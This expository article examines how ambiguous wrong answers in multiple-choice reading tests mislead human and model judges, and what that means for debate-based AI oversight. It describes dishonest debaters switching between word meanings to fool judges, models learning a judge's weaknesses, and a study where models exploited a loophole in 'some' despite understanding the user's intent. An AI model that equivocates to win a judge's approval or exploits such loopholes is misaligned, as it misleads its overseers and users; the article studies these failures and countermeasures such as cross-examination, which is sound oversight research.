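# Wrong answers that win on wording: ambiguous distractors in multiple-choice tests and their effect on human and model judges

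## What it means for a wrong answer to win on wording

A multiple-choice item consists of a question, called the stem, and a short list of possible answers. The answer that the question-writer has marked as correct is the key, and the others are distractors. Teachers use these items to test students. AI developers use them to test language models, the systems behind chatbots, because a computer can score thousands of answers by comparing each one with the key.

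This kind of scoring assumes that people who understand the material will pick the key, and that people who pick a distractor have failed to understand something. That is usually true, but sometimes a careful reader who knows all the relevant facts picks a distractor because its words are true in an ordinary sense. A distractor that attracts readers in this way is wording-based.

### A ship behind a ridge

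In a short story made up for this example, a pilot parks a ship behind a ridge. A patrol walks along the other side, sees nothing and goes home. The stem is "Why did the patrol miss the ship?" The key is "It was hidden", and one distractor is "It was invisible".

In everyday use, "invisible" can mean impossible to see, as when people call radio waves invisible. In that sense the distractor is false, since anyone who climbed the ridge would have seen the ship. The word can also mean not in view, as when people say a house set back among trees is invisible from the road. In that sense the distractor is true, since the patrol could not see the ship from where it walked. The strict reading is the sense that leaves the key as the only defensible answer, and the loose reading is the sense that makes the distractor defensible too.

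Another distractor might be "It had already taken off". A student who skimmed the story might choose it, but would correct the mistake after reading the paragraph in which the pilot parks the ship. Rereading wouldn't change the mind of a student who chose "It was invisible" on the loose reading, because that student already knows where the ship was and where the patrol walked, and disagrees only about what "invisible" means. This suggests a rough test for any distractor, which is whether readers change their choice when given the facts they missed.

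The test applies more clearly to readers than to options, because people can choose the same option for different reasons. A student who wrongly remembers that the ship had a cloaking device may also choose "It was invisible" and mean it strictly. That student has made a factual error, but the answer sheet looks the same as if they had meant the phrase loosely.

Even without the answer key, "hidden" would be the better answer, partly because it is correct whichever sense of "invisible" the reader has in mind, while the distractor is correct in only one. The distractor also explains little when read loosely. Saying that the patrol missed the ship because it was out of their view nearly repeats the question, whereas "hidden" at least implies that something was in the way. The difference can matter in practice, too. A commander who hears that the ship was hidden will send the next patrol around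 the ridge, while one who hears that it was invisible might order new sensors.

Even so, the case for the key is open to dispute, because "hidden" often implies that somebody meant to conceal the thing. If the pilot chose the spot only because the ground was flat, a clever advocate for "invisible" can argue that nobody hid the ship and it was just out of sight.

### Why the grader matters

In a classroom, a dispute over "invisible" loses a student a mark. Graders, the people or programs that score answers, matter more in AI development because developers use their scores to train models as well as to compare them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or rank a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings and use its predictions as the reward in further training. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise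 Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this process trains models to sound truthful, whether or not they are.

The same worry appears in research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Barnes and Christiano (2020) argue in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* that a reward based on human judgment would not work well for an AI with superhuman knowledge of physics, even if it works well for less capable systems. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) expected human evaluation to become non-experts overseeing experts.

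Often the grader is itself a model, and then the link between a judgment and a reward can be very direct. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, describes training a language model to argue for each of two answers while a second model, the judge, picked between them. The main reward for a speech defending option A against option B was:

reward for A = judge's logit for A − judge's logit for B

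A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible output before converting scores into probabilities, and the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If a judge puts 70 percent on "invisible" and 30 percent on "hidden", the speech for "invisible" earns a reward of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and the speech for "hidden" earns about −0.85. This calculation does not use the answer key, so if the judge accepts the loose reading, training will produce more speeches that rely on it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used a related reward, the judge's expected final confidence in the speaker's side.

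Some evidence suggests that models learn a judge's weaknesses. In early runs, Radhakrishnan found that the arguing model learned to begin its case for a wrong answer by conceding that the right one might look correct at first glance. The problem went away once the judge was also being trained. This was a stylistic habit, so it does not show that models discover ambiguous words in the same way, but they would have the same incentive to do so.

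### Debate, consultancy and the hidden passage

In a debate, two debaters argue for opposing answers and a human or model judge chooses between them. Khan and colleagues ran a fixed three rounds, with both debaters writing at the same time, while Michael and colleagues let the judge ask questions and decide when to stop. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's false claims, so that honesty becomes the better strategy. Michael and colleagues explain that this depends on it being "harder to lie than to refute a lie". But in the ship example, a debater defending "It was invisible" can describe the ridge, the patrol and the parked ship without saying anything false, so the opponent has no lie to refute.

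Consultancy is a comparison procedure in which a single consultant argues for an assigned answer, which is right half of the time. The judge sees both options and can usually question the consultant, but nobody argues for the other answer. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which one person faces one expert of unknown honesty. Its typical failure has little to do with wording. In a transcript from Khan and colleagues, for example, the question was why nobody in a small town had heard of a man named Haron Gorka. The correct answer was that he was an interstellar visitor. A consultant assigned to argue that he was using a fake name quoted several puzzled locals and left out a line about his people's travels between the stars. The judge leaned toward the fake name, with 55 percent confidence. Seeing the missing line would probably have been enough to correct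 the error, which is not true in the case of "invisible".

Both procedures usually take place in a hidden-passage setting, where the debaters or the consultant can read the source text and the judge sees only the quotes they choose. The name comes from Radhakrishnan's task "Hidden Passage QuALITY", which is named after QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the two debaters together could reveal only about 1.8 percent of an average story per round. The software marks a quote as verified if it matches the text exactly, which protects the judge against made-up evidence but does not help the judge decide what an option means. For example, the verified sentence "The patrol looked up at the ridge and saw nothing" fits "hidden" and "invisible" equally well.

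The judge's instructions also affect what counts as a mistake. Michael and colleagues asked judges to work out which answer the original question-writer had marked as correct, so a debate over an ambiguous item became a debate about what that writer had in mind. One judge initially favored an option partly because it seemed too clever for a writer to have invented as a distractor. They note that a system answering real users has no question-writer to consult. The right reading then depends on why the person is asking. The strict reading of "invisible" is the useful one for the commander planning another search, and a system that persuaded the commander to accept the loose reading would have done harm without saying anything false.

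### Three faults that look alike

The word "ambiguous" covers several different faults that can lead a judge to pick an option other than the key and have a decent argument for it. These faults need different repairs.

| Fault | The ship item with this fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | The writer marks "It had already taken off" as correct | Mark the right option, or write one if it is missing |
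| Two correct options | "It was hidden" appears beside "The ridge blocked the patrol's view" | Replace one of them |
| One correct option beside a defensible wrong one | "It was hidden" appears beside "It was invisible" | Reword the distractor, for example as "Nobody could have seen it from anywhere" |

A wrong key is an error about the facts. Michael and colleagues publish a case from a story called "Rx", in which doctors belong to a Red or a Green service. The stem was about the two groups' specialties, and the options were "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". Neither is right, since the services in the story stand for medicine and surgery. One debater first pointed this out, with quotes, and then guessed at what the question-writer had been thinking. The judge, who admitted to being deeply confused, settled on "Unknown" at 60 percent and was marked correct, which is no evidence that the judge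 found the truth. Careful reading by others had not caught the problem either, since the researchers drew their questions from a pool in which every annotator with unlimited time had chosen the key.

An item has two correct options when both are true on any sensible reading. This can happen without any ambiguous word, because the options may not exclude each other. One of Radhakrishnan's sample debates was about the relationship between an old woman, Mrs. Perkins, and a young man named Johnny. The answer marked correct was that Johnny is amused by her, and the distractor was that she uses him to carry out her plan. A person can be amused by someone who is using him, so only the events of the story can make the distractor wrong. If she did use him, a judge who chose the distractor would have made no error about the story or the language, and marking that choice wrong would measure only agreement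 with the question-writer.

The remaining fault lets a wrong answer win on wording. A sample debate from Arnesen and colleagues is similar to the ship example, although the ambiguous words are different. The question was "What did he want to ask his girlfriend?", and the options were "To marry him forever" and "To live with him for awhile". In the story, the man has rehearsed the line "Will you be provisionally mine?", but he privately admits that his love goes further than the arrangement he plans to propose. One debater relied on the rehearsed line and the other on the private feeling, both with real quotes. They disagreed about whether "want to ask" refers to the question he intends to ask or the one he would ask if he dared. The first reading seems more natural, since a wish he keeps to himself is not obviously something he wants to ask, but a judge who chose the second would not have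 misunderstood the plot.

A defensible wrong option differs from a second correct one by degree, and a small change to the stem can turn one into the other. Suppose the stem were "How would you describe the ship from where the patrol stood?" The added phrase calls for the loose reading, so "It was invisible" becomes as good an answer as "It was hidden". Existing labels do not always separate the two cases. When Michael and colleagues sorted the causes of judges' mistakes, they used the tag "Bad Question" for false presuppositions and plainly wrong answers, and a separate tag, "Focuses on semantics", for questions that depend on slight differences in meaning. Their debaters also rated each key from 1 (wrong) to 5 (right), and chose the midpoint, "disputable", about one time in ten. A midpoint rating could mean that both options were true, or that one word had two senses.

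Researchers testing whether debate helps a judge find the truth have good reason to avoid all of these items, because a disputed key makes accuracy hard to interpret. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every annotator with unlimited reading time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. They then set the key against the best distractor, the wrong option that such readers find most tempting. They would have excluded an item like the ship before any debate if its readers had noticed the two senses of "invisible".

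## Close reading of single items: word sense, scope and salience

In the ship item, one adjective causes all of the trouble. Items in published datasets are more complicated, and it helps to separate three ways their wording can make a wrong answer tempting. In a word-sense problem, the stem or an option contains a word with two meanings or a near-synonym of the right word, and one reading of that word makes the distractor defensible. In a scope problem, readers disagree about how much a phrase covers. Words such as "all", "only", "first" and "main reason" can cause this, and so can a distractor that is true of one part of the text but not of the part the question is about. In a salience problem, the distractor repeats a vivid or quotable detail that is true but does not answer the question.

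*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains examples of all three, although its creators tried hard to avoid ambiguity. They hired 22 writers, most of them with a degree or professional experience in literature or teaching, and asked for difficult questions with one clear answer. They also encouraged the writers to produce difficult distractors. These two requests are hard to satisfy together, because a distractor that is nearly right may differ from the key only by a fine point of wording.

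### What counts as humble

One QuALITY question is about Si Pond, a retiring space pilot. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) prints it with two short arguments, one for each option, commissioned for an experiment with human judges. The stem is "What clearly showed a sense [of] humbleness presented by Si?" The key is his "lack of awareness that he would be considered a celebrity" at a bar called the Kudos Room. The distractor is his "quaint behavior at the banquet" where he received a gold watch.

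The writer defending the key argued that Si looked up to the Kudos Room, which he had dreamed about while alone in his spacecraft. When a woman named Natalie recognized him there, he seemed surprised and played down his achievements. On this account, a humble person is someone who does not think of himself as important.

The writer defending the distractor began with Si's attitude to money. People in Si's profession expected a high standard of living and valued symbols of prestige such as gold watches, but Si wanted only enough to meet life's necessities and would have preferred something more practical than a watch. In this argument, "humble" means having modest wants, which is close to its meaning in "a humble cottage" or "a humble meal."

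Both meanings are ordinary English, and the two arguments do not contradict each other about the events of the story. Si could be both surprised by his fame and content with a small pension. A judge who accepted every fact in both arguments would still have to decide what "humbleness" means.

Other words in the item help the second argument. "A sense" of humbleness is a weaker claim than humbleness itself, so a hint of it might be enough. "Quaint behavior" is vague enough to cover almost anything Si did or felt at the banquet. The argument is about what he wanted, not anything he did there, and two of its three quotes concern his retirement income.

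The word "clearly" makes the question harder, because both options can show some humbleness and the judge has no standard for deciding which shows it more plainly. Without the word, a judge could reject an option that showed no humbleness at all. "Clearly showed" may also favor the distractor, since other people can see how a man behaves at a banquet but have to infer what he is unaware of. Both writers echoed the word without comparing the two scenes. One wrote that Si "clearly puts the Kudos Room on a pedestal", and the other wrote that "it's clear that Si doesn't care for symbols of prestige".

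The distractor is still the weaker answer. The third quote offered for it says Si would have liked "something a bit more tangible in the way of reward", which suggests he wanted a better present. An opponent could point this out without settling what "humbleness" means. But the key has weaknesses too. Si may have been unaware of his fame only because he had spent so long in space, and one of the quotes supporting the key describes him as "gratified" when Natalie is excited to meet him.

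A better stem would be "Which of these shows that Si did not think of himself as important?" This rules out the argument about modest wants and drops "clearly". If the question-writer intended the other meaning, the stem could be "Which of these shows that Si was content with little?", though the Kudos Room would then look like the odd choice.

It is hard to know how many readers the original wording misled. Parrish and colleagues selected a distractor if at least three of five hurried readers chose it or if more than half of the readers with unlimited time named it the best distractor, so an option could qualify on hurried readers' mistakes alone. The writers also did not know which option was the key when they wrote, so the one who defended the banquet may have believed the argument.

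Better evidence on rewording comes from a different kind of item. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) presents a dataset of sentence pairs whose relation depends on how the reader interprets one of the sentences. Nine annotators judged how "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" related to "The cat was not hit by a car". Seven thought the first sentence left the matter open, and two thought it contradicted the second. "I'm afraid" can express a worry or politely deliver bad news. When the sentence began with "I'm worried" instead, all nine said the matter was open, and when it began with "I'm sorry to share that", all nine said the sentences contradicted each other. So the split came from the phrase, not from careless annotators. The new stems for Si would need a similar test to show that they work.

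### How much a phrase covers

A debate transcript from Khan and colleagues contains a good example of a scope problem. The question asks who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters of a story. In both options, she is Eddie's friend and neighbor and goes on a hike with him. In the key, they look for radioactive minerals, find none and have lunch. In the distractor, they hike through the hills behind the college, "where he teaches her all about isotopes".

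Eddie explains isotopes to Teena at dinner, after the hike. On the strict reading, "where" places the lesson on the hike, so the distractor is false. On the loose reading, the option as a whole describes Teena's part in the two chapters, as the stem asked, and that part includes being taught about isotopes. The debater assigned to the distractor first claimed that the lesson happened on the hike. After the opponent corrected this, the debater switched to the loose reading and argued that Teena's role as a learner extended beyond a single conversation. The judge noticed that the lesson took place at dinner and chose the key with 85 percent confidence.

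Part of the problem is that the stem covers two whole chapters, while the options mostly describe one outing. The dinner would be irrelevant if the stem were "What do Teena and Eddie do on their hike?"

A stem can also leave out a time. Pang and colleagues print a question about how someone named Sara feels about a Chevrolet advertisement. The key is that she is sorry she did not watch all of it before she reacted, which implies that she felt differently at first. Two of the distractors are that she is upset at its glorification of the military and that she is frustrated by its treatment of a Mexican family. If either describes her first reaction, it was true until she changed her mind, and "does Sara feel" does not specify which time is meant. Adding "by the end" to the stem would fix this. Most people who had only 45 seconds with the text got the question wrong. Perhaps a quick search for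 "Chevrolet" took them to her first reaction, but they may have just run out of time.

Questions that begin with "why" have a similar weakness, because people usually do things for more than one reason. Khan and colleagues mention a QuALITY question that asks why an author tells a story about his vehicle. The correct answer is that he wants to make a point about what has the most impact on the economy, and one distractor is "To talk about how fast he drives". If the story mentions his speed, then in a narrow sense he did tell it to talk about how fast he drives. Asking "What larger point does the author use the story to make?" would exclude this reading. Most people still answered the original question correctly, even in 45 seconds, which suggests that a defensible loose reading may attract hardly anyone.

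Some stems reverse the question, as in "Which word least describes McGill?" This works if three of the words fit McGill and one does not, but if two do not fit at all, it is unclear which fits least. Pang and colleagues classified 500 questions and found 19 stems with "not", "except", "least" or a similar word. Of these, 13 were among the 251 questions that most hurried readers had failed and 6 were among the other 249. The numbers are small, and failure under time pressure suggests that such questions are slow to answer, not that they are ambiguous.

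Linguists have studied scope in much simpler sentences. "A child climbed every tree" can mean that one child climbed all of the trees, which is called the surface reading because it follows the order of the words. It can also mean that every tree was climbed by some child, possibly a different one each time, which is called the inverse reading. If this sentence were a multiple-choice option about a story in which three children each climb a different one of three trees, it would be false on the surface reading and true on the inverse reading. The surface reading would therefore be the strict one and the inverse reading the loose one.

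Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, compared language models with people on sentences of this kind, using human ratings that Fang had collected for an earlier study. Participants read short stories that each supported one of the two readings and rated how acceptable the sentence was on a seven-point scale. There were 12 sentences for each order of "a" and "every", and each sentence appeared with both kinds of story. English speakers found the inverse reading harder to accept. According to Fang and colleagues, people in experiments show this preference more strongly for "A child climbed every tree" than for "Every child climbed a tree". One explanation is that the second sentence is still true if all the children climbed the same tree, so readers can accept it without choosing between its meanings.

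This is mildly good news for question-writers, since people resist the loose reading most in the sentence where it could make a distractor defensible. But the participants rated sentences without comparing options or hearing anyone argue for the less natural reading, and an advocate might make that reading easier to accept.

The model results are of historical interest, because the largest of the seven models had only seven billion parameters. Fang and colleagues measured surprisal, which is higher when a model assigns a sentence a lower probability, after each kind of story. For English sentences like "Every child climbed a tree", a Llama model trained on English had an average surprisal of 3.1 after surface stories and 3.4 after inverse stories, matching the human preference. For sentences like "A child climbed every tree", the averages were 4.4 after surface stories and 4.0 after inverse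 stories, the opposite of the human preference. The different wording of the two kinds of story may explain part of the difference. Even so, the reversal is a reason not to assume that models interpret an option as people do.

*Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (2023) compared how people and the model Codegen-16B interpreted ambiguous sentences. People's preferences between two readings shifted with the choice of words, even when the structure stayed the same, while the model gave most sentences of the same type the same extreme probability. A question-writer therefore cannot approve a sentence pattern once and reuse it with new nouns and verbs, because readers may interpret the new version differently.

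A model can choose a loose reading even when it understands the intended one. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many of their objects as possible but also to comply with a user, who then asked for "some" of them. The 2024 model Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one in 318 of 480 trials, although in a separate multiple-choice check it always recognized that the user wanted more than one. Other models, including those in the Qwen family, tended to give away several. The study tested agents, not judges, but a debater assigned to defend a distractor has a similar reason to choose the convenient reading while knowing what the question-writer meant.

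### True details that do not answer the question

In another transcript from Khan and colleagues, the question is "Why is Conners upset with Bridges?" The keyed answer is that Conners received a report of unprofessional behavior. The distractor is that a Senator chewed Conners out because Bridges was trying to get information. The most memorable line in the quoted scene is Conners scolding Bridges for "getting a senator's secretary drunk to obtain information".

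That line appears in the story, and it shares the words "senator" and "information" with the distractor but neither word with the key. It does not imply that the Senator ever spoke to Conners, though it can easily seem to support the distractor. A consultant assigned to the distractor quoted it in all three speeches. The judge kept asking for evidence that someone had "chewed out" Conners, and the consultant eventually admitted that the text did not specify a direct confrontation. The judge chose the key with 85 percent confidence.

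One repair would be to put the vivid detail in both options. If the key were "Conners had heard how Bridges got information from a senator's secretary", the quote would match the key at least as well as it matches the distractor, and the judge would have to consider what each option means.

In a similar case, the judge chose wrongly. In the story, two visitors from space, Paul and the narrator, meet in Tangier and talk about their work. Paul is doing research for a meat company and explains that his people consider humanoid flesh a delicacy. The narrator stirs up conflicts for tourists to watch. The question was "What is Paul doing in Tangier?", and the debater assigned to the distractor quoted the narrator's description of his own job and attributed it to Paul. The judge could not tell who had said what and leaned toward the distractor with 55 percent confidence, partly because the software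 had verified the quote.

Salience explains this mistake only in part. Paul's line about eating people is at least as vivid as the narrator's line about tourists, so a judge who followed the more striking quote could have gone either way. The judge also didn't see the words "I asked him", which come just before Paul's answer in the story and would have shown which job was his. Khan and colleagues attribute the error to the honest debater, who repeated the same quote in every round. A stem such as "What does Paul reply when the narrator asks what he is doing on Earth?" would have encouraged both debaters to quote the question along with the answer.

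Pang and colleagues tested a rule that always chooses the option with the largest share of words that also appear in the article. It picked the key 26.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four options. If distractors generally shared more words with the article than keys do, the rule would have scored well below 25 percent. However, the rule counts "the" as heavily as "senator", and it compares each option with the whole article, while a judge in the hidden-passage setting sees only a few quotes. It also does not test whether matching words attract human readers.

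### An illustrative model of the judge

A small calculation can show how much a loose reading might cost. The numbers are made up for illustration. Suppose that a judge takes the loose reading of an item with probability q. Both options then look right, so the judge picks the distractor half of the time. Otherwise the judge takes the strict reading and picks the distractor 5 percent of the time, through ordinary mistakes. The chance of error is:

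error = 0.5 × q + 0.05 × (1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.45 × q

| q | Errors after a loose reading | Errors after a strict reading | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 4% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 2% | 32% |

Raising q from 0.2 to 0.6 increases the error rate from 14 to 32 percent, although the judge knows the story equally well in both cases. Even if better evidence eliminated the judge's ordinary mistakes, the error rate at q = 0.6 would fall only to 30 percent. Rewording the item to eliminate the loose reading would lower it to 5 percent.

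The most doubtful assumption is that loose readers pick the distractor half the time. A judge who sees that "hidden" is right in both senses of "invisible" will pick the distractor less often, even on the loose reading. A skilled advocate might raise the figure. If it rose to 70 percent, the error rate at q = 0.6 would be 44 percent.

A researcher also cannot infer the cause of the errors from the error rate alone. A rate of 14 percent could come from a judge with q = 0.2, or from one who always reads strictly and gets the facts wrong 14 percent of the time. To tell them apart, the researcher could reword the item and give it to new judges. If the rate fell from 14 to 5 percent, dividing the 9-point drop by 0.45 would give q = 0.2.

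The error rate for a whole test also depends on how many items have this problem. If one item in ten had q = 0.6 and the others had no loose reading, the overall error rate would be 7.7 percent, not far above 5. If half of the items were like that, it would be 18.5 percent. We cannot learn from close reading which of these is nearer the truth, because people usually publish examples that illustrate something. Khan and colleagues chose their transcripts to show typical successes and failures, and *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* includes 142 hand-picked examples. Pang and colleagues drew the questions about Sara and the vehicle at random, but they printed only six questions from that draw. The humbleness item shows that someone can build a serious case for a wrong answer on the second meaning of a word. Finding out how often that is possible would require checking a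 large random sample of items.

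## Theory: how an ambiguous claim survives challenge in a debate

A debater can argue for a wrong answer by relying on a second meaning of a word. The opponent can point out the second meaning and ask the judge to ignore it, but this did not work reliably in debates that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. The main researchers, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving, describe the problem in *Writeup*.

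The team used short physics puzzles with surprising answers, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 percent of the time within ten minutes. In the early debates, participants could write whatever they liked. The dishonest debater often ignored awkward questions, or claimed not to understand them, and kept returning to the most convincing part of their case.

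The team divided debates into rounds. Each debater supports a position with two to four smaller claims and objects to some of the opponent's claims. The next round covers only one disputed objection, and the debate keeps narrowing this way until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. A wrong answer has to depend on a false step somewhere, and this format is meant to let the honest debater steer the judge to it. But it also made ambiguity a bigger problem, because each new round drops much of the context that showed what a phrase meant.

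### A claim with two readings

Suppose a debater wants the judge to accept a false conclusion, Y, and argues as follows:

1. X is true.
2. If X is true, then Y is true.
3. Therefore, Y is true.

The ambiguous claim X can be read as X1, which is true but does not imply the conclusion Y, or as X2, which implies Y but is false.

| Reading | Is step 1 right? | Is step 2 right? |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | Yes | No |
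| X2 | No | Yes |

A sound argument would need a reading with "yes" in both columns, and there isn't one. But the debater claims to have meant X1 when the opponent attacks step 1, and X2 when the opponent attacks step 2. This is a form of equivocation and closely resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under pressure.

A debater defending "It was invisible" can do the same. If the opponent says that anyone on the ridge could have seen the ship, the debater replies that "invisible" meant out of view from the patrol's path. If the opponent says that being out of view hardly explains anything, the debater replies that of course nobody finds a ship that can't be seen. Each reply sounds fine alone, so the judge would have to compare them to notice that the first relies on the loose reading and the second on the strict one.

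When a phrase has only two readings, the honest debater can ask which one the opponent means before choosing what to attack. The problem becomes serious when a phrase has more readings than the debaters have room to sort out.

### The iceberg with air in it

The team saw this in a debate about an iceberg floating in a tub of water, with an air bubble trapped inside the ice. One debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases, so the water spills over". Displacement is the amount of water a floating object pushes aside.

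A floating object displaces its own weight in water. For example, an iceberg weighing 90 kilograms, with trapped air that weighs almost nothing, displaces 90 liters of fresh water. At first, 80 of those liters might be ice below the waterline and 10 might be air. When the air escapes and water takes its place, the iceberg settles until 90 liters of ice are below the waterline. The displacement of the ice alone rises from 80 to 90 liters, but the displacement of the ice and air together stays at 90 liters, so the water level does not change.

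Here X is "the iceberg's displacement increases" and Y is "the water spills over". If "the iceberg" means only the ice, X is true but no water spills. If it means the ice and the air together, X would make a full tub overflow, but X is false. The dishonest debater can use the first meaning when the opponent questions the increase, and the second when the opponent questions whether the increase would cause a spill.

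The phrase has other ambiguities. "The displacement due to the iceberg" could mean the space the ice takes up below the waterline or the water its weight displaces. "Weight" could mean mass times gravity or the slightly smaller downward force left after subtracting the buoyancy of the surrounding air. The iceberg also displaces some air. Whether a statement about displacement is true could depend on any of these choices.

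### Why the judge can't just punish vagueness

The team rejected a rule that whoever makes an ambiguous claim loses, because the honest debater will inevitably say ambiguous things too. In their format, a claim and all the claims supporting it had to fit into 250 characters, or about 40 words. Clarifying just one term as "the volume of water pushed aside by the ice together with any air still trapped inside it" uses 89 of those characters.

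The honest debater can instead try to describe the switch to the judge. In the iceberg debate, they would say that the other side first needed the total displacement to rise and is now defending only a rise in the part due to the ice. The team thought this might sometimes work, but it was unreliable in practice. The judge has to keep two versions of an unfamiliar concept in mind and remember where each was used. A word like "invisible" should be easier, because the judge already knows both senses.

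Judges also can't treat every request for clarification as stalling. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the iceberg's density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and whether the overall density stayed constant, then added a new question. The team describes this as playing for time, but the request for clarification was reasonable, and a judge could easily have taken it for an honest attempt to be precise.

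### Cross-examination

The team's solution was to let each debater question earlier copies of the other. It works like this:

1. A debater writes a claim that contains an ambiguous phrase.
2. The opponent writes a question about the phrase, in at most 200 characters.
3. A copy of the debater, as it was just after writing the claim, answers in at most 200 characters. The copy knows nothing about the objections that came later.
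4. The opponent can ask a moderate number of times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.
5. The opponent attacks whichever step of the argument the answer has made false.

The copy does not know which step is under attack, so it can't choose the reading that would help defend that step. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a debater quotes.

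In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask the copies whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers both the ice and the air or just the ice. If the copies usually say just the ice, the honest debater accepts that the displacement rises and attacks the claim that water spills over. If they usually say both, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If the copies contradict each other, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

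A toy debate about prime numbers shows how cross-examination stops a debater from switching between two meanings of a word. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to the claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7), and then to the claim that two primes lie "between 5 and 10". The numbers up to 5 contain three primes, so two more would make five. If "between" includes 5, the range contains two primes, 5 and 7, but the sum counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, nothing is counted twice, but the only prime in the range is 7. Under cross-examination, the dishonest debater says that the range starts above 5. The honest debater can then show that the count is wrong, and the judge only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10.

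A language model is easy to copy because one can run it again on an earlier version of the transcript, but people are harder to copy. One of the team's proposals for human debaters was to use teams of two, with one partner out of the room. The absent partner would later see only the early part of the debate and answer the same question. If the other side could tell the two answers apart, the team that had changed its story would lose. The researchers had not tested this. A reader of *Writeup* suggested a simpler version, in which partners lose if they give different answers to a yes-or-no question, but noted that it could hurt honest teams, because an opponent could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest people would disagree.

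Some ways of making debaters commit themselves take less effort. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) required each debater to argue consistently from a general position. For example, a debater defending the false statement that the United States had only supported exploratory research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s also had to argue as if nobody had ever built an aircraft that could reliably reach the speed of sound. The researchers worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise exploit ambiguous language and end up saying the same thing as their opponents in different words. This rule fixes a debater's overall position, but not the meaning of any particular phrase.

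### What the complexity result assumes

A mathematical argument also supports cross-examination. In the original formal model of debate, the human judge is replaced by a computer program whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, for instance as its square or cube. If both debaters play perfectly, this program can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. According to *Writeup*, debate with cross-examination can also solve problems in NEXP, the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, even if the solution is far too long for the judge to read.

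Without cross-examination, the length of the transcript limits which questions a debate can settle. A computer can work out who should win by trying every possible sequence of moves, one at a time, which takes only enough memory to hold one transcript.

Ambiguity arises when the debate is about something too large to write down. For example, a dishonest debater might claim a false final result for a computation with 2ⁿ steps. If the contents of the computer's memory at each step fit into the transcript, the honest debater could ask for the contents at the halfway point, attack whichever half contained an error, and repeat. After 20 rounds, a computation of about a million steps (2²⁰) would be reduced to a single step that the judge could check. But if the contents are too large, the debaters can only summarize them, and each summary is consistent with an enormous number of exact states. The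 midpoint summary may be consistent with the beginning on some readings and with the end on others, although no reading is consistent with both. This is the same problem as with X1 and X2, but with far too many readings to ask about one by one.

Cross-examination lets the honest debater ask isolated copies of the dishonest debater for single digits of the exact state. If their answers are consistent, the dishonest debater has in effect committed to a complete state without writing it down, and the search for the false step can continue. If not, the honest debater can show the judge the inconsistency.

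Real debates do not meet the assumptions behind this result. In the model, the judge never misjudges a simple claim, the copies are perfectly isolated, the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the honest debater can predict how the other's copies will answer.

The assumption of unlimited computing power particularly concerned the team. Barnes once played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong, because without friction its conclusion would have allowed a perpetual motion machine, but could not find the false step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) similarly objects that the original PSPACE result requires the opponent to identify the false subclaims, which may be much harder than producing them. Its alternative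 only requires the opponent to know which subclaims matter enough to the outcome. But its analysis treats human judgment as a black box that answers queries, which leaves out how a person interprets a query's wording.

The team also suspected that a debate with cross-examination has no equilibrium, a set of strategies that neither side would want to change. Debaters have to be unpredictable to one copy of themselves while coordinating with others, which could make training unstable.

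The team also worried that a copy might evade a question about a claim, for instance by saying that the question is badly framed. They argued that a debater who won't commit to a claim should not be able to build on it later, because the opponent can show the judge the refusal. But they thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method. In the ship debate, a copy might say that "invisible" means whatever an ordinary speaker would mean by it, which sounds cooperative but leaves the word's meaning unsettled.

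### When nobody changes the meaning

Cross-examination is designed to catch a debater who switches between readings, so it does little against one who takes the loose reading at the start and keeps to it. Every copy of the debater defending "It was invisible" could say that "invisible" means out of view from the path. The opponent would then know what to attack, but the judge would still have to decide what kind of answer the question called for, as in the argument about Si Pond's modest wants.

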